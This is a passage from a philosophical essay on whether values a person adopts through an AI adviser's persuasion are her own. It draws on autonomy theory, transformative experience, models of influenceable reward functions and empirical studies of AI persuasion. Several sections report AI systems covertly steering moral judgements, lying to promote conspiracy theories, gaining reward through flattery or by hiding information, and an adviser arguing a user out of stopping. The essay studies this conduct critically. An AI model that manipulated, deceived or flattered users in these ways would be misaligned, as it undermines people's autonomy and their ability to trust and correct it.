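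A person can influence someone without subjecting her to his will. If he uses a threat or an offer, she is not subjected as long as she could reasonably have refused. If he changes what she wants, she is not subjected as long as she would have endorsed his intention had she known what he meant to get her to do, and how. A smoker who hires a hypnotist to help her quit is not subject to the hypnotist's will, but she would be if he also secretly gave her a desire to buy his book.

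Rational persuasion usually passes this test, because people are generally happy for others to convince them of the truth with good reasons. But Garnett doesn't exempt it, so even a sound argument can be a form of subjection. Suppose a parent clearly does not want anyone to convince her that her missing child is probably dead. Someone who convinces her anyway subjects her to his will, however good his evidence is.

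Whether this applies to Ines depends on what she would have learned about the adviser's plans. She might have been curious if she had heard that it meant to show her the best arguments about future people and expected her to change her mind, but she might have gone home if she had heard that she would leave ready to sign away half her savings. Asking her now would not settle the matter, because Garnett discounts any endorsement that results from earlier subjection, so that the subjection cannot be justified by the approval it produces. The answer therefore depends on what Ines would have said beforehand.

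His account can't be a complete theory of authentic values, because a stroke could leave Ines with a value that isn't hers without subjecting her to anyone's will.

### Power that nobody uses

Garnett holds that being *liable* to subjection is what reduces autonomy. He imagines a man who inherits a slave, has no interest in owning one, and mostly leaves him alone. The slave's freedom still depends on his master's inclinations. This idea is republican in Philip Pettit's sense. *Republicanism* (1997) defines freedom as *non-domination*, or not living under someone else's power to interfere at will. Republicans have mostly worried about coercion, and Garnett extends the idea to subtler kinds of control, such as psychological manipulation.

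Suppose two advisers could have given Ines the argument in version C, word for word. One is a retired teacher who has only this one good argument and could not have talked her into anything else. The other could have led her to any view it liked, but it believes this one and uses only the argument. By Garnett's standard, Ines is less autonomous with the powerful adviser, but it is less clear that her value is any less her own.

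She may hold the value by the adviser's permission, since it could have led her to a different one, but that isn't enough to make the value not her own. She holds all her other values by its permission too. The adviser could have talked her out of loving her children, for example, but it left that love alone. If unused power were enough, her love for her children would have stopped being hers on the day she met the adviser. That can't be right about a love she has had for decades, and which is still hers even though she holds it less securely than before.

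Garnett can accept this, because he is describing *global* autonomy, which belongs to a person or a life, rather than the *local* autonomy of a particular choice or attitude. He says that someone who is very hard to manipulate may fall under another's will on one unlucky occasion and remain highly autonomous. The imbalance is therefore a fault in Ines's situation, and becomes a fault in her value only if she depended on the adviser's restraint when she acquired it. She did in version D, but in version C she could check the whole argument herself.

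If Ines's situation is the problem, the remedy is to make her harder to push around. Garnett lists legal protection, confidence in one's own competence, and critical reflection among the things that do this. Confidence helps because people who lack it drop a belief as soon as someone disagrees. But Ines knows the adviser reasons better than she does, so some deference is sensible. Garnett also admits that arrogance, though unattractive, would protect her.

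He explains why reflection helps by imagining two schools that instil values, only one of which teaches its pupils to question them. Teachers at that school can't predict what their pupils will later make of the lessons, so they have less control over how the pupils live as adults. An adviser that could predict Ines's reflections would keep its control even if she reflected constantly, so she would also need some control over the conversations themselves.

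### Directing and redirecting a change

In her workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), Nora Ammann argues that people's values are malleable, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in them nor prevent legitimate ones. For her, legitimacy depends on how a change comes about, whatever the merits of the new value. In a series of posts, *The Value Change Problem*, she suggests that a change is legitimate to the degree that the person directed it and could slow, stop or redirect it.

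Her examples are three people who come to love jazz. A man who slept through part of a concert suspects that he is missing something his friend can hear, and listens attentively for weeks until he hears it too. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system shows Finley a stream of videos about it. Within weeks, Finley is obsessed.

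The attentive listener could have stopped on any evening. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings freely, but the cult then weakened her ability to leave. Ammann finds Finley's case mixed. Finley could have closed the app but never set out to like jazz. The company behind the recommendations also has commercial aims and may profit from compulsive viewing.

The listener's case draws on Agnes Callard's theory of *aspiration*, the effort to acquire a value that one can't yet fully appreciate. An aspirant acts on *proleptic* reasons, which rest on a vague grasp of some good that she hopes to understand clearly later. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) quotes Callard's view that aspirants need mentors, but that a mentor cannot "implant a love of music", which the aspirant has to develop herself.

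Whether Ines was an aspirant depends on how the month began. Perhaps a documentary about nuclear waste made her suspect that her indifference to the future was a blind spot, and she went to the adviser to find out. Or perhaps she wanted help with her pension and the adviser brought up future generations, in which case she is more like Finley. But whether she was an aspirant doesn't settle whether the value is hers. Daniel, snowed in with a library, opened the books out of boredom and never aspired to love open inquiry, but he could have closed any book he opened.

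Being able to stop is not enough either. In version A, Ines could have ended any conversation, but a lie determined where the conversations went. A person can redirect a conversation only with some idea of where else it might go. In version B, Ines could have asked the adviser for the case for special duties, but only if she had noticed that it was missing.

In version C her control is limited in a different way. She could have stopped listening, but once she understood the argument she could not choose to reject it, just as one cannot choose to reject a proof one understands. Ammann's criterion therefore makes more sense as a requirement on the conversations than on the moment she became convinced.

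Sharma and colleagues had to draw a similar line when they classified real conversations with AI assistants. Their instructions exclude cases in which a user engages with the assistant's perspective but forms her own conclusions, and cases in which correcting a factual mistake naturally leads her to adjust a value. But applying the first exclusion to Ines would require already knowing whether her conclusion was her own, which is the point in dispute.

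### Agreeing to an unknown result

Ines might have authorised the whole month in advance, but she could not have known what she was agreeing to. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) examines choices of this kind. In Paul's sense, an experience is transformative if it teaches a person what something is like in a way that nothing else could, and also changes her core preferences or goals. Paul's main example is becoming a parent. People can't know what parenthood will be like for them before the child arrives, and they will care about different things afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* lists religious and ideological conversion among the proposed examples.

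Paul's critics reply that people can learn a good deal in advance, for instance by helping to raise a much younger sibling. Similarly, Ines probably knows people who care about the distant future, and can imagine being one of them. But she can't foresee which view she will hold after the month. To predict that, she would need to know the arguments, and if she knew a convincing argument, she would already be convinced.

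Statistics would help a listener a little. If half of the adviser's previous listeners had changed a basic value, she might put her own chances of doing so at one in two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Moss argues that a figure like this gives a person knowledge only if she can rule out belonging to some group with different odds. This is very hard to rule out when the adviser tailors its arguments to each listener.

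The same ignorance is also a problem in medical ethics. Egerton (2023) argues that the existing literature does not solve the problem that transformative experience poses for informed consent. But people seem able to consent to unknown results. A volunteer in the first trial of a drug knows that nobody can list its side effects, and agrees on that understanding. She still needs to know what the doctors will do, how long the trial will last, and how she can withdraw.

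Ines could likewise agree to a method without agreeing to a conclusion. She might consent to a month of honest argument about future generations, with the best case for each side. That wouldn't permit the adviser to start arguing about her marriage, just as the smoker's agreement with the hypnotist didn't cover the book. If she instead told the adviser to change her values however it thought best, nothing it did could fall outside the agreement, and her consent would give her very little protection. Lang compares such an arrangement to selling oneself into slavery, and argues that nobody can coherently use a personal adviser to hand over all authority to it.

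Sometimes a person directs a change by giving up the ability to stop it. An alcoholic may check into a clinic that keeps its doors locked for four weeks, and his sobriety is still his own. This is sensible because he knows what he will be like if the treatment works. Consent depends more on being able to withdraw it when the result is harder to foresee, so Ines, who doesn't know what she will be like, needs a way out more than he does.

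Ines should at least be the one who decides to begin. Silver (2026) argues in *Don't Tell Me to Change* that people have a right not to undergo transformative experiences, because it is important to be the author of one's own life. Akhlaghi (2022), in *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, defends a right to choose such experiences in order to discover who one will become. On his view, other people may try to prevent the choice only if something morally outweighs that right. So Ines may turn the adviser away, and her children may not stop her from going ahead merely because they dislike the person she might become. *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?* quotes Akhlaghi's right as a right to decide "autonomously", so it gives less support to a month that the adviser talked her into.

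### When the adviser argues against stopping

Suppose Ines may end the month whenever she likes. On the twelfth day she feels uneasy and says she wants to stop. The adviser replies that people often feel this way just before they give up a prejudice, and that she would regret losing her nerve. She thinks this over, agrees, and stays. The adviser may be right. But if it can talk her out of stopping every time she wants to, her right to stop no longer limits its power.

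Breaking the month into small decisions doesn't solve this. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) describes the suggestion that people can choose a major transformation rationally and authentically by taking it in small steps. Someone who could not sensibly choose to become an astronaut all at once could choose space camp, then a simulator, and so on. Ines also chooses each morning whether to go back. But the adviser changed her a little the day before, so a series of free choices might take her somewhere she would have refused to go at the start.

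Her right to stop would protect her better if she could act on a doubt before the adviser answered it, without having to win an argument first. Any of three arrangements would allow this. The conversations could end after a week unless she restarted them after several days at home. The adviser could promise not to discuss whether she should continue. Or she could give her cousin the power to call a pause.

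She could also leave instructions for her later self, such as a rule that she must wait a year before making any large gift. *The problem of value change* considers a related question, whether advance medical directives lack moral authority once dementia has changed the patient's values. The case for binding Ines is weaker in one way, because she will still be competent and able to object. A year's delay seems acceptable partly because it leaves the final decision to her. A permanent ban on giving would put her under the control of an earlier self whose views she no longer shares.

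Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose that designers of AI systems regulate how those systems change people's preferences over time. One of their principles, *bounded influence*, limits how far and how fast a system may shift those preferences. Both limits are necessary. An adviser that could move Ines by at most 2 points a day on a 100-point scale could still move her 60 points in thirty days. A 20-point cap on the total would prevent this, but it would also stop her from accepting the argument in version C, however good it was. *Constructive Alignment* allows the baseline to vary with the setting, so an educational system might have to match a human tutor.

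*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes instead that the more power a system has over what people come to prefer, the stronger the requirements should be for disclosure, reflective endorsement, and ways to contest or reverse its influence. This responds to the imbalance without forbidding persuasion. Reversal is the hardest of these to provide because Ines can't unhear an argument, and at best someone can make sure she hears the replies.

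### Old values, new values or both

Any limit on persuasion raises the question of whose values to use in judging the result. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a person's current state of mind determines how she scores each thing an AI system does, and the system's actions can change that state of mind. The designer must then decide which state of mind's scores to use.

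A simplified version of Ines's case, with invented numbers, lasts two months. Each month, the adviser either argues for valuing future people or keeps quiet. If it argues, she has the new value by the end of that month and keeps it. Otherwise, her values don't change. A month of argument is worth −10 by her old values and +15 by her new ones, and a quiet month is worth 0 by either.

| Adviser's plan | Total by her old values | Total by her new values |
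|---|---|---|
| Quiet, then quiet | 0 | 0 |
| Argue, then quiet | −10 | +15 |
| Quiet, then argue | −10 | +15 |
| Argue, then argue | −20 | +30 |

If her *initial* values are the standard, the adviser should keep quiet throughout. But the same standard would protect any values she started with. Had she begun with the new value, the adviser would have to keep arguing for it indefinitely, and win her back if she ever drifted away. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They also show that the standard can favour changing someone. Their example, adapted from Derek Parfit, is a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his initial values would push him into poetry and keep him there even though it made him miserable.

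If her *final* values decide, the adviser should argue in both months, since it then scores +30 by the values it has given her. This is self-ratification, because an adviser that could make her equally enthusiastic about neglecting the future would score just as well. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this standard, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. An answer can then earn a high rating by flattering them or hiding information.

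Scoring each month by the values held that month doesn't remove the adviser's incentive to argue. Two months of argument score −10 and then +15, a total of +5, which is better than staying silent. If the adviser had only one month, it would do better to stay silent, because it wouldn't have time to benefit from the change in values.

The cautious alternative requires every self Ines could become to consider the plan at least as good as doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues call such a plan *unambiguously desirable*. A course on spotting misleading statistics might qualify, if both the old and the new Ines would value it. Every plan that includes arguing for future people scores below zero by her old values, so the adviser would have to stay quiet even if it had the argument from version C.

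This rule becomes stricter as the adviser becomes more powerful, because it counts every state of mind the adviser could produce. An adviser that could turn Ines into a fanatic would also need the fanatic's approval. The rule would allow a sufficiently persuasive adviser to do almost nothing. Someone who objects to the imbalance itself might welcome this, but it would also deprive Ines of the best arguments available to her.

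One compromise, proposed by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, is to weight the different selves. If her old values have weight *w* and her new ones 1 − *w*, two months of argument are worth −20*w* + 30(1 − *w*), or 30 − 50*w*. The adviser should argue if *w* is below 0.6 and keep quiet if it is above, but this calculation gives no way to choose *w*. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) reports simulations in which tying AI systems more strongly to people's past preferences lowered the population's utility. This result is evidence against anchoring to the past only if one has already decided how to measure utility when people's values change.

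Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They also observe that retelling an example with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. The table has the same limitation. It records what Ines thinks of the adviser's plan but not how the adviser changed her, so its numbers could describe two months of lies as easily as two months of sound argument. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people score the *transitions* between their states of mind.

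If Ines's old and new selves both hate being lied to and respect a fair argument, both could reject version A and accept version C without settling whose values are better. An adviser should therefore be especially reluctant to change her views about methods of persuasion.

### Advisers that must decide whether someone has changed

Personal AI advisers would face this choice in ordinary conversation. Lang imagines an adviser that keeps two models of its user, one of who she is now and one of who she hopes to become, and gives advice meant to bring the two closer together. Eventually the user will say that a model is wrong. The adviser may have misread her from the start, she may have changed her values, or she may be disowning an ideal out of *akrasia*, weakness of will, because living up to it has become hard.

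Lang calls the difficulty of telling these apart the *Anchoring Problem*. An adviser that "drops anchor" holds its user to the values she started with, and may fail to recognise a real change of heart. One that "chases the horizon" accepts whatever she says today, and may indulge every lapse. His solution is *co-reasoning*, in which adviser and user owe each other reasons. The adviser may doubt what she says about her values but must explain why, and it asks for more justification when a change is sudden, large and poorly motivated. It can't overrule her decisions, but it may decline to update its models until she has justified the change.

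This is sensible between rough equals. But suppose that six months after signing the trust, Ines learns that her daughter can't pay the rent. She tells the adviser that she no longer believes people three centuries from now have the same claim on her. The adviser may answer that she still believes it and only finds it hard to live by. To show that she has really changed her mind, she would have to win an argument with the adviser about what she believes. If the adviser won too easily, she would be locked into the value she had adopted, even though every exchange was polite and every reason relevant.

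Lang recognises a related danger, which he calls the *Interference Problem*. People tend to give machines too much authority, so a user may accept a false description of herself and then change to fit it. He recommends that advisers influence their users sparingly by default, and points out that friends, advertisers and politicians already shape people's values, often without their consent. They do, but the adviser in Ines's case has a particular conflict of interest, because it would be judging whether to preserve a change it caused. The burden of proof should therefore fall on the case for keeping the change. When Ines says she wants to return to a value she held before she used the adviser, it should take her word for it, and any argument for staying as she is should come from somebody else.

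## Measured effects of AI persuasion on moral views

Researchers have begun to measure how far AI systems can move people's moral judgements. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* describes an experiment in which Yue Teng and colleagues asked 53 young adults to read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. Participants rated how immoral each behaviour was from 1 to 9, talked with a chatbot for five minutes, and rated the same behaviour again. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the behaviour and tried to change the rating. In the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight behaviours again.

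The persuasive bot argued for leniency if someone's rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and in a random direction if it was exactly 5. It was instructed to bring up foreseeable harm and neglected alternatives when arguing for strictness, and motives, pressure and the chance to put things right when arguing for leniency. It was also instructed never to reveal which way it was pushing. This is close to version B of Ines's case, since the considerations were real but the bot chose them because they supported its side.

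Judgements became both stricter and more lenient, depending on which way the bot argued. Only 26 people had rated any of the discussed behaviours low enough for the bot to argue for strictness. Their average rating of those behaviours rose from 3.2 to 4.4 straight after the conversation, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Where the bot argued for leniency, the average among all 47 people fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. After the neutral chats, the average hardly changed at first and then fell from 5.5 to 5.4.

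### Whether the shifts were real

A bot that always argues towards the middle of a scale can look persuasive even if it has no effect. Unusually high or low ratings are partly due to chance, perhaps a passing mood, so a person's next rating tends to be closer to the average, an effect called *regression to the mean*. Teng and colleagues checked for it by dividing the ratings from the neutral rounds into those above and below 5, and comparing each group with the persuaded ratings on the same side. Only the persuaded ratings changed between the first and second rating, so the immediate shift seems to be real.

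The two-week result is less secure. By then the high ratings in the neutral rounds had also fallen, although nobody had argued against them. Teng and colleagues infer that the persuasion lasted because the persuaded ratings held steady over those two weeks. But if the unpersuaded ratings were drifting down towards the persuaded ones, the bot's effect was shrinking. Measuring how much of it was left would require comparing the change from first to last rating in the two matched groups, which the paper doesn't report.

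Teng and colleagues' overall index of persuasion has a related fault. It counts any movement towards the bot's side as positive for the persuaded ratings, which nearly always means movement towards the middle. But it counts only upward movement as positive for the neutral ratings, so high ratings drifting down cancel out low ratings drifting up. Regression to the mean would therefore raise the persuaded score but not the neutral one. They also describe the effect as growing stronger over the two weeks, but the change between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant in either direction.

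The bot also probably did not change anyone's *values*. On average, participants stayed on the side of the midpoint where they had started. For example, someone who thought the teacher had behaved badly came to think he had behaved slightly less badly. The researchers had picked behaviours that people in a pilot study rated near the middle of the scale, so that ratings could move either way. The bot's effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoers was weak and inconsistent. Mele's definition of a value includes a motivation, and a half-point change in a rating is weak evidence of one.

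Something similar may happen in politics. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested an AI system instructed to strengthen or weaken participants' views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but the study found no evidence that they made anyone more confident. This loss of confidence matches only part of Ines's case, since she also gained a new view.

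### Two bots with opposite principles

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a design that avoids the midpoint problem. They built two chatbots on the same language model. One reasoned from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they do more good than harm, and the other from utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effect on overall well-being. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two bots, assigned at random, and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again.

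A person who refuses to harm one stranger to save several may strongly respect the rule against harming, or may care little about how many people are saved. Lyu and colleagues therefore used a scoring method that estimates respect for the rule (the deontological inclination) separately from concern for the number saved (the utilitarian inclination). Each bot strengthened the inclination it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged. Immediately after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their deontological inclination and 0.98 in their utilitarian one. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average.) Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73.

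No group had a neutral chat, so the experiment can't show how much people's answers would have changed just from judging the same dilemmas repeatedly. But the experiment assigned people to bots at random, so repetition and regression to the mean should have affected both groups alike, and neither easily explains why the groups moved apart. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the Hong Kong one that a chatbot's influence on moral judgement can last for two weeks. A second experiment found that the shifts carried over to people's opinions of social and political policies.

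Lyu and colleagues call the decay slight, though the deontological difference shrank by about two-fifths in two weeks. They take the remaining difference as a sign that participants had internalised the arguments and were not just going along with the bot. That is reasonable, since participants had nobody to please at the final session, although some may have remembered their earlier answers. But internalising a value in this sense means only that it lasts without further pressure, and an implanted value would also do that.

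### How much better AI systems are at persuading

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest comparison with human experts, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the main studies, British participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or AI persuader, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did. The debaters had chosen the topics, had researched them for about eight hours each, and stood to win up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. They also moved people 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

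Forty-three of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their past conversations. This did not significantly improve their results. The coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers made it write messages of human length at human speed. Normally, the AI wrote about 294 words per message and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. With those limits, it made about 12 claims. Across human and AI persuaders, the number of claims strongly predicted how far people's views moved.

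So the AI's advantage appears to come more from the number of claims it makes than from finding better arguments. Its listeners are in a position a little like Ines's in version D. A typical conversation lasts 14 minutes, so 37 claims come to more than two a minute, and hardly anyone could check them that fast.

The imbalance is still far smaller than the one in Ines's case. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with human persuaders, depending on the group. The AI failed to win over more than half of its opponents, so it was far from able to talk people into almost anything. Results also depend on the system. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that they outperformed standard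 campaign advertisements, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

Most of the effect also wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, and 2,782 re-rated their policy. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

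People may do things in the meantime that they can't undo. In another of these experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Those who talked with the AI gave 21 pence more than a control group, and those who talked with canvassers from a fundraising firm gave 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate, but the charity had kept the original donations. If Ines's conviction faded at a similar rate, the trust would still hold money she gave because of a view she had mostly lost.

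### What people notice

Participants rated the persuasive and neutral bots as equally likeable and equally convincing. Teng and colleagues concluded from this that participants were unaware of the persuasive bot's influence, but that doesn't follow. The neutral bot had been chatting about pets, and it is hard to say what it means to be convincing about pets. The ratings also left out the obvious question of whether participants thought the bot had been trying to change their minds.

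In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, an experiment on financial advice, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank the shares of three drug companies as investments, discuss them with an AI system, and rank them again. Real market data supported several sensible rankings. The AI argued for one that the researchers had assigned in advance, and presented it as its own judgement. For half the participants, it tied its arguments to facts about their lives and values, such as their job, age or income, without changing the recommendation or the evidence.

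This tailoring raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35.0 to 59.2 percent, and moved rankings towards the one the AI had recommended. It had no detectable effect on how correct, intelligent, likeable or trustworthy people thought the AI was, but those who received tailored arguments reported that the AI had influenced them more. Equal ratings of two chatbots are therefore not evidence that participants failed to notice being influenced.

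The result also suggests that being aware of the influence gives limited protection against it. People who felt the influence still moved, even though the AI was instructed to remind them periodically that the decision was theirs. Those who started further from the AI's ranking moved more towards it while judging its advice *less* correct, though they also had more room to move. These were choices among investments, and people may guard their moral views more carefully. But Ines could similarly know that her adviser had influenced her without knowing how much of her new value depended on the way it had matched the argument to her life.

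People may also resist persuasion less when they think it comes from an AI. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which participants debated matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Many participants thought of an AI's position as fixed, so they saw little point in challenging it.

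That is a mistake about the purpose of arguing back. Ines objects in order to test whether a step is sound, not to change her adviser's mind. If she stops objecting, she has done less to make the conclusion her own, even when the argument is sound.

Listeners also cannot rely on a sense that something is wrong. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The researchers instructed the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Participants rated the model that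 promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative than the one that debunked it, and afterwards they reported more trust in AI.

This is a mild but real form of agreement that doesn't depend on the merit of the arguments, though it has limits. Debunking produced more of the very large changes in belief, and later corrections could reverse the effect of the false arguments. Instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. Listeners did little to filter out false claims themselves, so much depends on the people who build and instruct the system.

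### Persuasion in ordinary use

Nearly all these experiments had people talk to a persuader about a set topic. Outside an experiment, people can ignore a chatbot or ask it about something else. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation.

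Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments like the ones above probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that there is no evidence of persuasion outside studies that matches their results.

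The covert effect may have been small partly because few people spend much time discussing economic policy with a chatbot. If so, the result is reassuring about a system that adds a persuasive remark when the chance arises, but not about one that people consult for moral guidance every day. It is also less reassuring about Ines, whose case is much more like the open conversation, because she knew she was having an argument and went back to it for a month. Openness removes one objection to what her adviser did, but open persuasion was also about ten times as effective as covert persuasion in this experiment.

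### Looking for distorted values in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for harm in ordinary use by having language models classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. They distinguished the potential for distorted value judgements from actual distortion. A conversation has this potential when the user hands moral judgements over to the assistant, for instance by repeatedly asking whether she is a good person or by saying she trusts its judgement more than her own. Severe cases made up between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations. In moderate and severe cases, users almost always asked for the moral verdict themselves and rarely disputed it.

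The classifiers detected no case in which a user's values had actually been distorted. They detected users adopting false beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and taking actions they later regretted in 0.018 percent. The three categories have different tests, so these results do not show that assistants mislead people about facts but leave their values alone.

Sharma and colleagues counted a value as distorted only if the same conversation showed both that the user had adopted it from the assistant and that the user had later regretted or disowned it because of the assistant's influence. The researchers acknowledge that people may regret a change without coming back to tell the assistant, or may take years to recognise it.

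Even with a longer record, a process that leaves people approving of their new values would never appear in these figures, however common it was. The instructions classify a change as genuine moral learning if the user has thought about the assistant's view, integrated it, and feels that the result "authentically represents their values". Ines would pass this test as easily in version A as in version C, just as she would pass the test of endorsement alone.

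The test for false beliefs doesn't depend on regret, because a classifier can compare what a user says with what is known about the world. It can therefore detect false beliefs in users who still hold them, as most users in these cases did. Values can't be checked this way unless researchers decide which values are correct, and Sharma and colleagues deliberately avoid doing that because they think people must discover their values for themselves.

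User satisfaction is not a reliable measure of whether a conversation distorts values. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. Conversations that met the test for actually distorted values received one less often than average, but this was almost inevitable because the test requires regret.

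### What nobody has measured

No published study appears to have measured whether the views people take from an AI system are their own. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes two years of research with more than 80,000 participants, all of it about changes in what people believe and do. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) is closer to the question. They asked 1,800 people in the United States and Britain how they judge political campaigning through AI, including whether it is legitimate. But this concerns how a campaign treats voters, and a voter can reach a view of her own even after a campaign has treated her badly. Brick asked participants whether a fictional vegetarian was being true to herself.

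Researchers could ask participants whether a new view feels like their own. The answers would be hard to interpret, because people in the choice blindness experiments sincerely defended opinions that experimenters had given them using a trick clipboard.

The philosophical accounts suggest more informative tests. To apply Christman's account, an experimenter could show participants the chatbot's instructions and the considerations it had left out, wait a few weeks, and ask whether they wanted to disown the new judgement. The corrections that Costello and colleagues gave their participants are a partial version of this test, but they concerned beliefs about facts. To find out whether agreement depended on the quality of the reasons, the experimenter could have the same chatbot argue from flawed premises with half the participants and from sound ones with the rest. To test understanding, the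 experimenter could raise a new objection or ask participants for the best case on the other side, as Ines's cousin and children might.

A person could pass one of these tests and fail another. Someone might keep a judgement after learning everything about how the chatbot produced it, yet be unable to say why it was true or to tell a good argument for it from a bad one. An experiment could establish all of this, but whether the judgement was the person's own would still depend on which account of ownership is right.

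## Values that depend on which adviser one had

Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned people to a deontological or a utilitarian chatbot, and the assignment determined which way their moral judgements moved. Ines's values could have depended on chance in the same way. Suppose she could have had either of two equally able advisers, and got hers only because the other was busy that month. A week after signing the trust, she learns that the other adviser would have persuaded her that people in the far future count for even less than she had thought, and that she would have endorsed that view just as firmly.

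She might now doubt that her new value is correct, doubt that it is hers, or carry on as before. Most philosophical work on discoveries like this concerns the first doubt.

### Oxford and Harvard

In 1961 the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (not the Shlomo Cohen who writes about manipulation) could do his graduate work at Oxford or Harvard, and he chose Oxford because leaving Montreal for Europe seemed more exciting than leaving it for Massachusetts. There he learned to sort truths into analytic ones, true because of their meaning alone, like "all bachelors are unmarried", and synthetic ones, whose truth depends on more than meaning. In his second year he read W. V. Quine, the leading philosopher at Harvard, who denied that anyone could sort truths this way. Cohen didn't want to dismiss Quine just because he disliked the conclusion, so he worked hard at the arguments and decided they were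 bad.

G. A. Cohen studied at Oxford and accepted the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths. Most philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard agreed with Quine in rejecting it. In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, Cohen says he can't believe this is an accident. He concludes that in some sense he accepts the distinction because he went to Oxford, which is no reason to think it sound.

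He doesn't mean that such beliefs are groundless. He imagines identical twins who grow up apart, one as a devout Presbyterian and the other as a devout Catholic. Both have reflected, and both can answer the usual objections. But when they meet, each realises that she would almost certainly hold her sister's faith if they had changed places, and neither can honestly say that her own grounds are better. Upbringing explains the *difference* between them, even if good reasons explain what their beliefs have in common. Cohen turns this into an argument:

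1. It is not rational to believe one thing rather than a rival when you know you lack good reason to prefer it.
2. You lack good reason to prefer it if you can't justifiably believe that your grounds are better than other people's grounds for the rival.
3. Many people who believe what they grew up believing can come to see that upbringing, not better grounds, explains why they believe it instead of the rival.

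The argument's conclusion is that these beliefs are irrational. Cohen could not easily fault the premises, but he found the conclusion hard to accept and was not sure the argument was sound. Boot, in a reply also called *Paradoxes of Conviction*, argues that the argument is fallacious.

The argument doesn't threaten every belief that depends on upbringing. Someone raised among flat-earthers would probably think the earth was flat, but people who know it is round needn't worry about that, because they have overwhelming grounds. Ines would like to say the same about the argument in version C. She could also say that a month of study has shown her a deeper case for equal concern than its critics ever see. Cohen rejects this second reply. An insider does see a deeper case for the home view, but has no reason to think that insiders on the other side see a shallower one. The busy adviser was equally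 able, so its case would presumably have gone just as deep.

### Arguments one happens not to have heard

Ines at least knows that the other adviser exists. Nathan Ballantyne thinks people should also worry about critics who never existed. Rationally Speaking (2012), a philosophy blog, reports a talk in which he pointed out that many people who chose other careers could have become philosophers, and that philosophers who died young could have contributed more. Either group might have raised objections that nobody has thought of.

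According to Fantl's (2020) review of Ballantyne's 2019 book, *Knowing Our Limits*, Ballantyne treats it as a historical accident that nobody has presented devastating objections to some controversial beliefs. That gives people a reason to be less confident in those beliefs, unless they have something to offset it. Supposing that someone would also have found replies to the objections doesn't help, because people would then be unsure which side would have won.

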